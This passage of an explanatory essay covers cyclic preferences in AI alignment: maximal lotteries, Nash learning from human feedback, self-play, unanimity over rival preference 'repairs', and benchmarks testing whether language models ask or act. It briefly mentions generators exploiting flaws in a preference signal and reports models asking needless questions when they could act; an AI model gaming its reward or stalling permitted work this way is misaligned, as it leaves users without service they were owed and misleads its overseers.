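which has the best possible chance of winning against its toughest opponent. That chance can't exceed 50 percent, because the opponent can always use the same policy. A theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that some policy reaches 50 percent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so they are in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

With a fixed list of options, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory that goes back to Germain Kreweras in 1965. A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise comparison.

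Let a, b and c be the shares of evenings on which the assistant books A, B and C. The woman's margins are 50 percentage points for A over B, 30 for B over C, and 20 for C over A. Against an opponent who always plays A, the lottery's expected loss from drawing B must equal its expected gain from drawing C, so 50b = 20c. Similarly, 50a = 30c against an opponent who always plays B, and 30b = 20a against one who always plays C. Since the shares add up to 1, the solution is a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5. Each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two.

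The table checks that nothing beats this lottery. Each entry is the share of all contests that the lottery wins by playing that option.

| Opponent | Wins with A | Wins with B | Wins with C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.3 × 50% = 15% | 0.2 × 25% = 5% | 0.5 × 60% = 30% | 50% |
| Always B | 0.3 × 75% = 22.5% | 0.2 × 50% = 10% | 0.5 × 35% = 17.5% | 50% |
| Always C | 0.3 × 40% = 12% | 0.2 × 65% = 13% | 0.5 × 50% = 25% | 50% |

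An opponent who mixes the options gets the average of these results, which is also 50 percent. But a policy that always plays A loses to C 60 percent of the time, and one that plays each option a third of the time loses to A 55 percent of the time.

Preferences that contain a cycle can still produce a single answer instead of a lottery. If the woman had a fourth option, D, that she picked more than half the time over each of the others, the equilibrium would be D every evening, despite the cycle among the other three. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer if and only if one answer beats all the rest. Otherwise, it is a lottery over at least three answers.

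### The penalty and the training

Developers rarely use the game in this pure form. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, often the model they started with:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

KL(π, μ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far policy π is from the reference μ, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Each player is penalized for its own policy's divergence from μ. Munos and colleagues include the penalty because the preference model is most accurate on answers like those it was trained on, and because the reference may be known to be safe.

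The penalty also guarantees a single equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) attributes to each player's payoff becoming strictly concave in that player's own probabilities. But the penalty shifts the equilibrium too. If the reference gives each of the woman's options equal probability and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 41 percent A, 22 percent B and 37 percent C, so A replaces C as the most frequent booking. A much larger τ would bring all three close to a third. The answer is unique only after someone has chosen a reference and τ, neither of which comes from the woman.

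A language model has far too many possible answers to solve the equations directly, so developers approach the equilibrium through self-play. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and the preference model compares them. Training then raises the probability of answers that do well against the model's other answers, and the process repeats. One common update is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π)),

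where η is the size of the step. If the woman's assistant starts with equal thirds, A wins 55 percent of its contests and becomes more common. That helps C, which beats A, and C's rise later helps B. The policy can keep circling the equilibrium in this way, even though its average over all rounds approaches it.

Averaging would require storing many old versions of a large model. Munos and colleagues avoid this by having the current policy play against a blend of itself and the reference. They prove that the latest version then approaches the penalized equilibrium in a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable probability. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts self-play to image generators. It keeps each new policy close to the previous one to stabilize training, and close to the reference to stop the generator from exploiting flaws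 in the preference signal. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the model unchanged, draws multiple answers to each prompt, and solves the game among those answers.

### Many people or one person

Most of this research is about disagreements between people. A majority vote among consistent raters can still produce a cycle, as it did among the woman's moods. Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a strict ranking. They rule out cycles within one person because these would make it impossible to align a model even with that individual.

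The game works without this assumption because it uses only choice rates. The woman's rates could come from her three moods, from preferences that really are cyclic, or from a crowd split in the same proportions as her moods, with 40 percent ranking the options A > B > C, 35 percent C > A > B, and 25 percent B > C > A. The maximal lottery is the same in all three cases, but its effect is different in each.

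When preferences come from many people, varying the answers prevents one group from always losing. Munos and colleagues give an example with three groups, which here make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the people. The first group prefers answer 2 to answer 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. A reward fitted to these preferences scores answer 1 slightly higher than the others, so a model that maximizes it always gives answer 1. The equilibrium gives answers 1 and 2 35 percent of the time each and answer 3 the other 30 percent. Munos and colleagues consider this a better match for the diversity of people's preferences.

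If the woman's preferences change with her mood, the assistant would book her current favourite on only 34.5 percent of evenings using the lottery, compared with 40 percent if it always booked A. If it asked about her mood first, it would book her favourite every evening. If her preferences are cyclic within a single evening, the lottery is unbeaten only until the assistant makes the draw. If it draws C, she would rather have B, and whatever else it draws, she would still prefer another option. This matters most for lasting decisions, where she must live with a single draw.

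### How common are cycles in training data?

Liu and colleagues simulated different mixtures of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6 percent of the mixtures produced a majority cycle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The probability that one answer beats all the others falls towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for three raters and n answers.

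Both theorems assume that raters draw their rankings at random from a model in which no answer is more than a fixed number of times as appealing as another. A question with one right answer and many wrong ones may not fit. The first theorem also counts cycles made up only of bad answers that a trained model would never give.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, looked for cycles in the verdicts of an AI judge, which developers often use in place of human raters. They distinguish cycles that can arise when a judge is inconsistent about a single criterion from those that can arise when it combines several criteria into one verdict, as the job candidate did with pay and prestige. On 100 prompts, their judge frequently produced cycles when it compared many answers. Asking it about each item on a checklist separately made cycles less common but did not eliminate them. This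 supports their view that both sources matter, at least for that judge. Neither this test nor the simulation measures how often human raters' choices form cycles.

### What recent methods gain

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a reward with a second component for cycles, much as HodgeRank separates the consistent part of a set of margins from the cyclic part. The combined model was tested on RewardBench 2, which measures how well preference models pick out good answers. With a small language model as the base, it scored 57.63 percent, compared with 56.40 for the best earlier preference model tested and 55.93 for a plain Bradley–Terry reward. With a larger base model, the scores were 70.95, 70.08 and 70.10, respectively.

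For the larger model, adding the cyclic component to the reward improved the score by 0.85 points, while the earlier method for representing cycles did no better than a scalar reward. These gains are only indirect evidence that the new model represents cyclic preferences well, because the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can tell valid answers from invalid ones, which doesn't require representing cycles. Huang and colleagues test cyclic preferences more directly with artificial data containing a three-way cycle and a fourth answer that beats all three. Their model learned both the cycle and the fourth answer's place above it, and did so faster than the earlier method.

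They also used their preference model to train a language model by self-play, relying mainly on the reward at first and gradually giving cycles more weight. On Arena-Hard, where an AI system judged answers to difficult prompts, the trained model won 46.8 percent of its comparisons, compared with 40.9 percent for a model trained with a Bradley–Terry reward.

Zhang and colleagues train a model to do well against an adversarial opponent on whichever checklist item the model is currently weakest at. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard and from 37.1 to 55.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. Combining the checklist scores into a single reward gave 42.5 and 41.4. A version of their method that replaced the adapting opponent with the model's starting point reached 47.6 and 51.2, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend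 on the opponent adapting. Concentrating on the weakest item is also a value judgment. A job candidate who cares mostly about pay might not want an assistant that always works on whichever aspect of an offer is worst.

### Is there always a preference to learn?

All these methods assume that a rater's choices express preferences, even if the preferences conflict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues question this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). They borrow the idea of a non-attitude from public opinion research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion about.

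Researchers searched PRISM, a public collection of rated conversations, for people who had rated exactly the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified 25 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences apparently constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement errors, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with an ordinary greeting.

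The sample is small, and it contains only inconsistent ratings, so 57 percent is not an estimate for ratings in general. The classification also depends on judgments about what could give someone a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model could do so, but not a routine greeting. The raters also scored answers instead of comparing them, so the results don't show how many cycles come from non-attitudes.

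The distinction still affects what an assistant should learn from the woman. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on. But her other two preferences are less certain. She picked B over C 13 times out of 20 and C over A 12 times out of 20. A fair coin tossed 20 times would land heads at least 13 times about 13 percent of the time, and at least 12 times about 25 percent of the time, so she may have no preference in either case. If her true rates were both 50 percent, every mixture of A and C would be a maximal lottery, and B would never appear. The assistant would then be booking B on a fifth of evenings only because of chance variation in her choices. It could find out more by repeating those two comparisons.

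### What the equilibrium leaves out

Choice rates also don't show how much people care. Suppose 60 raters slightly prefer one answer and 40 strongly prefer another. The equilibrium without a penalty always gives the first answer, and it would do the same if the 60 had the strong preference and the 40 the slight one. This is partly a limit of the data, since no method can recover strengths that aren't in the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about how much welfare can be lost as a result. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, each with their own rewards, and make one comparison each, the maximal lottery has the smallest possible worst-case loss of average welfare, apart from minor terms. When raters choose reliably, the worst case for a fitted reward is at least about twice as bad. This is a good argument for the lottery if the goal is average welfare, but someone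 who cares more about the worst-off would use a different standard.

The lottery can also respond oddly to small changes. If the woman had picked C over A 11 times instead of 12, she would get C on 56 percent of evenings. If she had picked it 9 times, A would beat both other options, and she would always get A. And if she had picked A over B 17 times instead of 15, A's share would fall from 30 to 25 percent, because C's share grows with A's margin over B. A fitted reward doesn't have this kind of reversal, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists as a failure of maximal lotteries.

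Their main objection is that both methods can ignore large minorities. If 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent another, an AI that fully maximizes reward or follows a maximal lottery gives the majority's answer every time. Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which requires each answer's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of people who rank it first. The strictest version picks a person at random and follows that person's first choice. Applied to the woman's moods, it would choose what she prefers in each mood in proportion to how often she is in that mood.

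| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize a fitted reward | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Nash learning with equal reference and τ = 0.1 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| First choice of a randomly drawn mood | 40% | 25% | 35% |

Comparisons alone don't usually determine what share of people rank each answer first. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison splits 50–50 and nobody ranks B first. The comparisons would split the same way if half ranked them B, C, A and the other half A, C, B, but then half would rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore find all the shares compatible with the comparisons and build a policy that stays roughly proportional across them. An adjustable setting lets developers give up some proportionality to favour an answer that beats all the others. Proportionality is less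 compelling for one person, because someone who picks tea over coffee 51 percent of the time may want variety or may want tea every day.

An assistant could also use the equilibrium to rule out options rather than to draw one at random. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems this way, counting every system with a positive probability in the equilibrium as a winner for the task at hand. This could remove many options from a longer list of evenings without ranking the rest. When the only options are A, B and C, however, all three are winners, and the assistant still needs another way to decide what to book.

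## Can an AI act only where the rival repairs agree?

An assistant that can't single out one repair could keep all the admissible ones and act only where they agree. Under this unanimity rule, one option is better than another if and only if every admissible repair ranks it higher. The graduate's range of exchange rates between pay and interest worked the same way. One law job ranked above the other at every rate in the range, but the ranking of law against design depended on the rate.

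For the woman with the free evenings, the three smallest repairs are the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The table shows which option in each pair each repair ranks higher.

| Pair | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A |
| B or C | B | B | C |
| A or C | A | C | C |

The three repairs split two to one on every pair, so the rule leaves A, B and C unranked. Suppose a fourth option, D, comes last in all three repairs. Then A, B and C are each better than D. The assistant can take D off the list, and if she already has a ticket for D, it can exchange it for a ticket for any of the others.

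Requiring less than unanimity wouldn't help with A, B and C. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) mentions supermajority voting as a rule that settles more comparisons than unanimity. But if agreement between two of the three repairs were enough here, her original cycle would return, as it did with a majority vote among her moods.

The assistant could instead leave only part of the cycle open. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considers AI systems whose objectives leave some pairs unranked, and proves that escaping a cycle this way requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open. If the assistant kept both A over B and B over C, transitivity would put A above C, and all three pairs would be ranked. It could keep one of her three preferences, but it would have to decide which, a decision it avoids under unanimity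 because it keeps none of them.

This may be closer to what she thinks than any of the repairs. Someone whose preferences are transitive but incomplete can choose in a cycle if she has to pick something every time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that developers usually collect preference data this way, without letting people answer that two options are incomparable. If the assistant never offered the woman that answer, being forced to choose may have caused her cycle.

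### Counting only unopposed choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) apply unanimity to a person's choices without constructing any repairs. Roughly, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes someone who, offered two options at a time, picks *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and *c* over *a*. Offered all three, she picks *a*. She never picks *b* when *a* is available, so *a* is better than *b*, and *b* is better than *c* for the same reason. But she has chosen each of *a* and *c* when the other was available, so neither is better than the other. Of the three, only *a* has no option better than it.

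If the economist knew only her choices between pairs, the criterion would rank the options in a cycle, with every option worse than another. Her choice from all three prevents this. The criterion can't produce a cycle when the data include a choice from every finite list. Given a list of the options in a supposed cycle, she has to pick one of them over the option ranked above it, which contradicts that ranking.

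Bernheim later proved that this is the only criterion that meets three conditions. It never ranks options in a circle, it ranks x above y whenever the person never chooses y over x, and it never implies that she could have improved on a choice that merits deference. A criterion that ranked fewer pairs would leave out a choice she always makes, and any additional ranking would contradict at least one of her choices.

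The criterion is very demanding with real data. The woman picked each of the three options over each of the others at least five times, so the criterion would rank none of them even if her choices formed no cycle. D isn't safely excluded either. If she chose D over A one evening because a friend was going, D would no longer rank below A, unless the assistant counted "D with a friend" as a different option.

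### Bounding what a change is worth

When the repairs assign amounts of money, the assistant can check whether they agree at a given price, as well as whether they agree on an order. The five repairs of the donor's answers about the birds put the value of saving 200,000 birds at between $88 and $8,000. They disagree about joining the large project at $200, but all five support joining it at $50. They put the value of saving 2,000 birds at between 88 cents and $80, so all five support declining the small project at $100.

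Economists have developed general methods for finding such ranges. Green and Hojman, in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, explain a person's choices as a compromise among simultaneous, conflicting preferences. Usually several sets of preferences could have produced the same choices, so Green and Hojman describe them all and calculate limits on how much a change could help or harm the person. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, do something similar for groups. They test whether a given distribution of goods would be efficient under any utility functions that fit people's past choices and, if not, measure how inefficient it is.

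The width of these limits depends on which explanations the economist allows. Dropping the repair that values each bird at 4 cents would narrow the donor's range, and adding one that values each bird at a dollar would widen it.

### Where extrapolated wishes converge

Coherent extrapolated volition includes a similar rule for humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky says a person's extrapolated wishes have "spread" when they are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on a decision she hasn't made yet. Someone unsure what kind of person to become may therefore have spread in many other wishes. When humanity's future course is unpredictable in this way, the AI should leave options open and wait.

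The strength and clarity of people's wishes also count, so this isn't strict unanimity. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

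Under strict unanimity, a single repair that ranked option D first would keep it on the woman's list. With Yudkowsky's asymmetry, an assistant could still refuse to book D if it was disastrous under the other repairs, but the assistant would need to know how bad D was under each repair, not just its rank.

If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI of this kind "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or it suspends itself or shuts down. Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as it was published, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on the rest of it. This caution makes sense when a mistaken action would be permanent but people could still get the benefit later.

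### Can language models tell when to act?

To follow the unanimity rule, an assistant has to notice when a disagreement doesn't affect what it should do. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues tested language models on this in October 2026. In one kind of task, a group is choosing an apartment, and the model doesn't know how the group would rank one pair. If the same apartment is best either way, the model should choose it. If the best apartment depends on the missing comparison, it should ask. If no apartment meets the limits on budget and commuting time, learning more about preferences won't help, so it should propose the smallest permitted change to those limits.

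For missing preferences, the test is whether the set

R = ⋂ Γ(p), over all complete rankings p that fit what the model knows,

contains anything, where Γ(p) is the set of acceptable actions under ranking p. If R contains an action, the model should take it. If an acceptable action is the one that ranks highest, the woman's three repairs have none in common, and her assistant should ask.

The 4,320 tasks come in matched pairs. The model should act at once in one task of each pair, and should first ask a question or propose a change in the other. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6 percent of all tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 came in tasks where it already had enough information to act. It failed to act at once in about 14 percent of the tasks where it should have, but went wrong in fewer than 1 percent of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Claude 5 Sonnet also erred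 mostly in tasks where it could have acted, which accounted for 468 of its 551 errors.

Li and colleagues then repeated half of the tasks with more explicit instructions. When they specified what an answer had to contain, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.6 percent. When they also asked for evidence, such as the action the model would take under each possible ranking, it reached 97.6 percent. Working through the cases seems to help a model see that a question is unnecessary. But the tasks with missing preferences had only two possible rankings, both of which the model could work out from the information it was given. An assistant that knows the woman only from her choices first has to decide which rankings are possible.

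*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a benchmark that is closer to that situation. It gave five models notes about 40 invented people, along with 541 requests that the notes couldn't settle. Some preferences depended on circumstances that the request left out, some habits kept changing, and some sources contradicted each other. In one case, someone asks what documents to gather for an equipment-damage claim, but the written policy conflicts with a verbal exception mentioned in the notes.

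Two AI judges scored the responses out of 20, and even the best model averaged below 15. All the models were better at noticing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it. When habits kept changing, they scored about 3.5 out of 4 for reporting the history accurately, but only about 1 or less for matching their confidence to the evidence. Fixed rules did not solve the problem. For instance, following the majority of the notes produced a tie in 28 percent of the conflicts about circumstances. Yang and colleagues had more success when a model first chose how to respond, for example by giving conditional advice, asking a question, or suggesting a reversible trial. All three models they tested then matched their confidence to the evidence better.

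So models asked too often in one benchmark and too rarely in the other. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues presented asking as a possible answer, while Yang and colleagues left models to find the conflict in ordinary requests. The scoring also differs. Yang and colleagues reward a well-aimed question in every case, even if some action would be right however the conflict was resolved. For example, the person with the damaged equipment should probably photograph it whichever procedure applies.

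### When the repairs agree on too little

The rule of acting only where the repairs agree is least useful when they disagree most, which is also when someone is most likely to want advice. *Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2008) shows how serious this problem can be when a policymaker applies the rule to a whole society.

Suppose a man shares a parking space with his neighbour. Each would pay at most $3 to use it for a day but would want at least $7 to give up a day, much like the students who valued a mug more once they owned it. If he has the space today, no price would suit them both. Now suppose his car also blocks the light from her window, a loss she values at $2. She would pay up to $5 to have the space instead of him, but he still wants $7. No deal makes both of them better off in every frame, so economists would call the present arrangement Pareto optimal,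 meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. If each had valued a day at exactly $5, whether buying or selling, she would have paid up to $7 and he would have accepted anything over $5, so they could have made a deal.

Mandler concludes that a small distortion like the blocked light would give a policymaker no reason to act. The published version, Mandler (2014), adds that even slight disagreement between frames can make every possible distribution of goods optimal.

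Bernheim replies that an honest economist should admit the ambiguity and look for evidence that some of the choices were mistakes, which would shrink the range. This is a good answer for a researcher, but less so for an assistant that has to book something by Friday. Replacing the rule with a detailed model of how people choose may not help either. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) points out that a leading model of limited attention can also leave options unranked.

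*Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler, 2016) proposes a remedy in which a planner judges which people would gain most from more of each kind of good, such as health care or schooling. If the benefit of each kind doesn't depend on how much people have of the others, and each extra amount adds less benefit than the last, there is exactly one best distribution. The planner never has to decide how anyone should trade health care against schooling. But reaching a single answer this way requires comparing different people's gains, which an assistant with only one client cannot do.

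### Doing nothing is also a choice

If an assistant makes a change only when every repair favours it, whatever is already in place will usually stay. If the woman's calendar had started with a standing booking for A, B or C, the assistant would have left it there, and whoever made that booking would have decided how she spends her evenings. This is awkward for a method that treats the starting point as a frame. Mandler describes people who stick with whatever they have because they can't form a preference. The rule correctly leaves their options unranked, but if the assistant then does nothing, the outcome still depends on the starting point.

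The assistant can avoid this by treating inaction as one more option. If booking nothing means spending the evening at home, and all three repairs rank that last, the assistant should book something. It may choose any option unless some other option beats it in every repair. This rule no longer favours the status quo, but it leaves the choice among A, B and C open. It also allows swaps between options when the repairs disagree about their order, so the assistant could end up with something worse than it started with unless it remembers what it has turned down, as the graduate did.

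Leaving options open has drawbacks too. If an assistant waits for the woman's preferences to settle, season tickets may sell out, and it will have unintentionally chosen single tickets for her.

### Who decides which repairs are admissible?

Every verdict of the unanimity rule depends on which repairs are on the list. If someone removes the order B, C, A, the remaining two agree that A is better than B. If someone adds an order with D at the top, the rule no longer excludes D. A designer could often get the answer they wanted by choosing the list, without appearing to rank the options.

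Bernheim tries to limit this freedom by letting an economist ignore a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, and that she would choose differently if she understood them. An American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus meets both conditions. An investor might also meet them if he will pay less for $10 growing at 6 percent a day for 15 days than for a promise of $24 in 15 days, which is worth practically the same. If he also fails a test on compound interest, an economist can disregard what he offers for the first investment and keep what he offers for the second.

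Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. Someone who opens a box of pears and says she would have been happier with apples may simply see things differently afterwards. But if she says she had forgotten that the box contained pears, she has identified a mistake.

Without a test like this, the criterion can give a wrong answer instead of no answer. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) mentions that the criterion can conflict with models in which people overlook some options. Someone who never reads past the first page of search results will never choose a hotel on the second page, so the criterion may rank that hotel below ones she would like less. Evidence of which hotels she looked at could correct this.

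The test doesn't settle everything that goes into the list. When someone plans one thing and does another with full information, Bernheim thinks neither choice is obviously the better guide, so he keeps both. An economist also has to decide what counts as part of an option and what counts as a frame. Bernheim suggests that the conditions under which someone chooses are frames, while the conditions under which they experience what they chose are part of the option. Norah's hunger when she picks a snack would then be a frame, and her hunger when she eats it would be part of what she is choosing. He accepts that other economists may draw the line elsewhere, but says his framework at least shows where they disagree. The economist still has to make the decision, but a framework that shows it has an advantage over a method that hides it.

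### What to do when the repairs disagree

When its objectives leave a choice open, an AI could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or search for a clearly better action. Eckersley considers these options, among others, and concludes that none is ideal. Each requires a judgment that the repairs don't supply.

The most obvious option is to ask the woman, and under the test used by Li and colleagues, the assistant would ask only questions whose answers would change what it does. But acting on her reply assumes that what she says today should override her earlier choices and whatever she may say next month. Even the students who had reconsidered their investments sometimes chose differently a few weeks later.

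Reversible actions let the assistant learn more before it commits her to anything. It could book single evenings and postpone the season ticket. But someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable and what counts as reversible. She can't get back an evening she has already spent, even though she can cancel a booking. A long trial can also change what she wants, as a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot changed some of its users.

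Another fallback is to minimize the largest regret. An action's regret under a given repair is how much worse it is than the best action under that repair. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and others have also used this idea to decide which question to ask a person next. The regrets for the donor's large project, which costs $200, are as follows.

| Repair | Value of the project | Regret if she joins | Regret if she declines |
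|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cents per bird | $8,000 | $0 | $7,800 |
| 0.39 cents per bird | $780 | $0 | $580 |
| 0.044 cents per bird | $88 | $112 | $0 |
| Fixed sum plus a little per bird | $88 | $112 | $0 |
| Slowly rising curve | $88 | $112 | $0 |

The largest regret is $112 if she joins and $7,800 if she declines, so the assistant should join, although three of the five repairs favour declining. Minimising the largest regret gives great influence to whichever repair contains the largest numbers. It also puts avoiding the worst possible error ahead of satisfying most of the repairs, which a cautious donor might accept but a donor on a tight budget might not.

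Weighting the repairs and adding up the results makes the influence of each one explicit, but extreme repairs can dominate here too. Suppose the assistant gave a weight of only 2 percent to the repair that values each bird at 4 cents, and divided the rest among the three that value the project at $88. It would still favor joining, because the expected gain of $156 from the first repair exceeds the expected loss of about $110 from the other three. If one of the repairs is what the donor really values, the weights can be probabilities, and evidence can improve them. Otherwise, they express how much each repair ought to count.

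The woman's case has no dollar values to weight, so the assistant also has to turn positions into points. If it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, and weights each repair by how often it matches her mood, it is using the Borda count again. This gives the order A, C, B, which isn't one of the three repairs the assistant started with.
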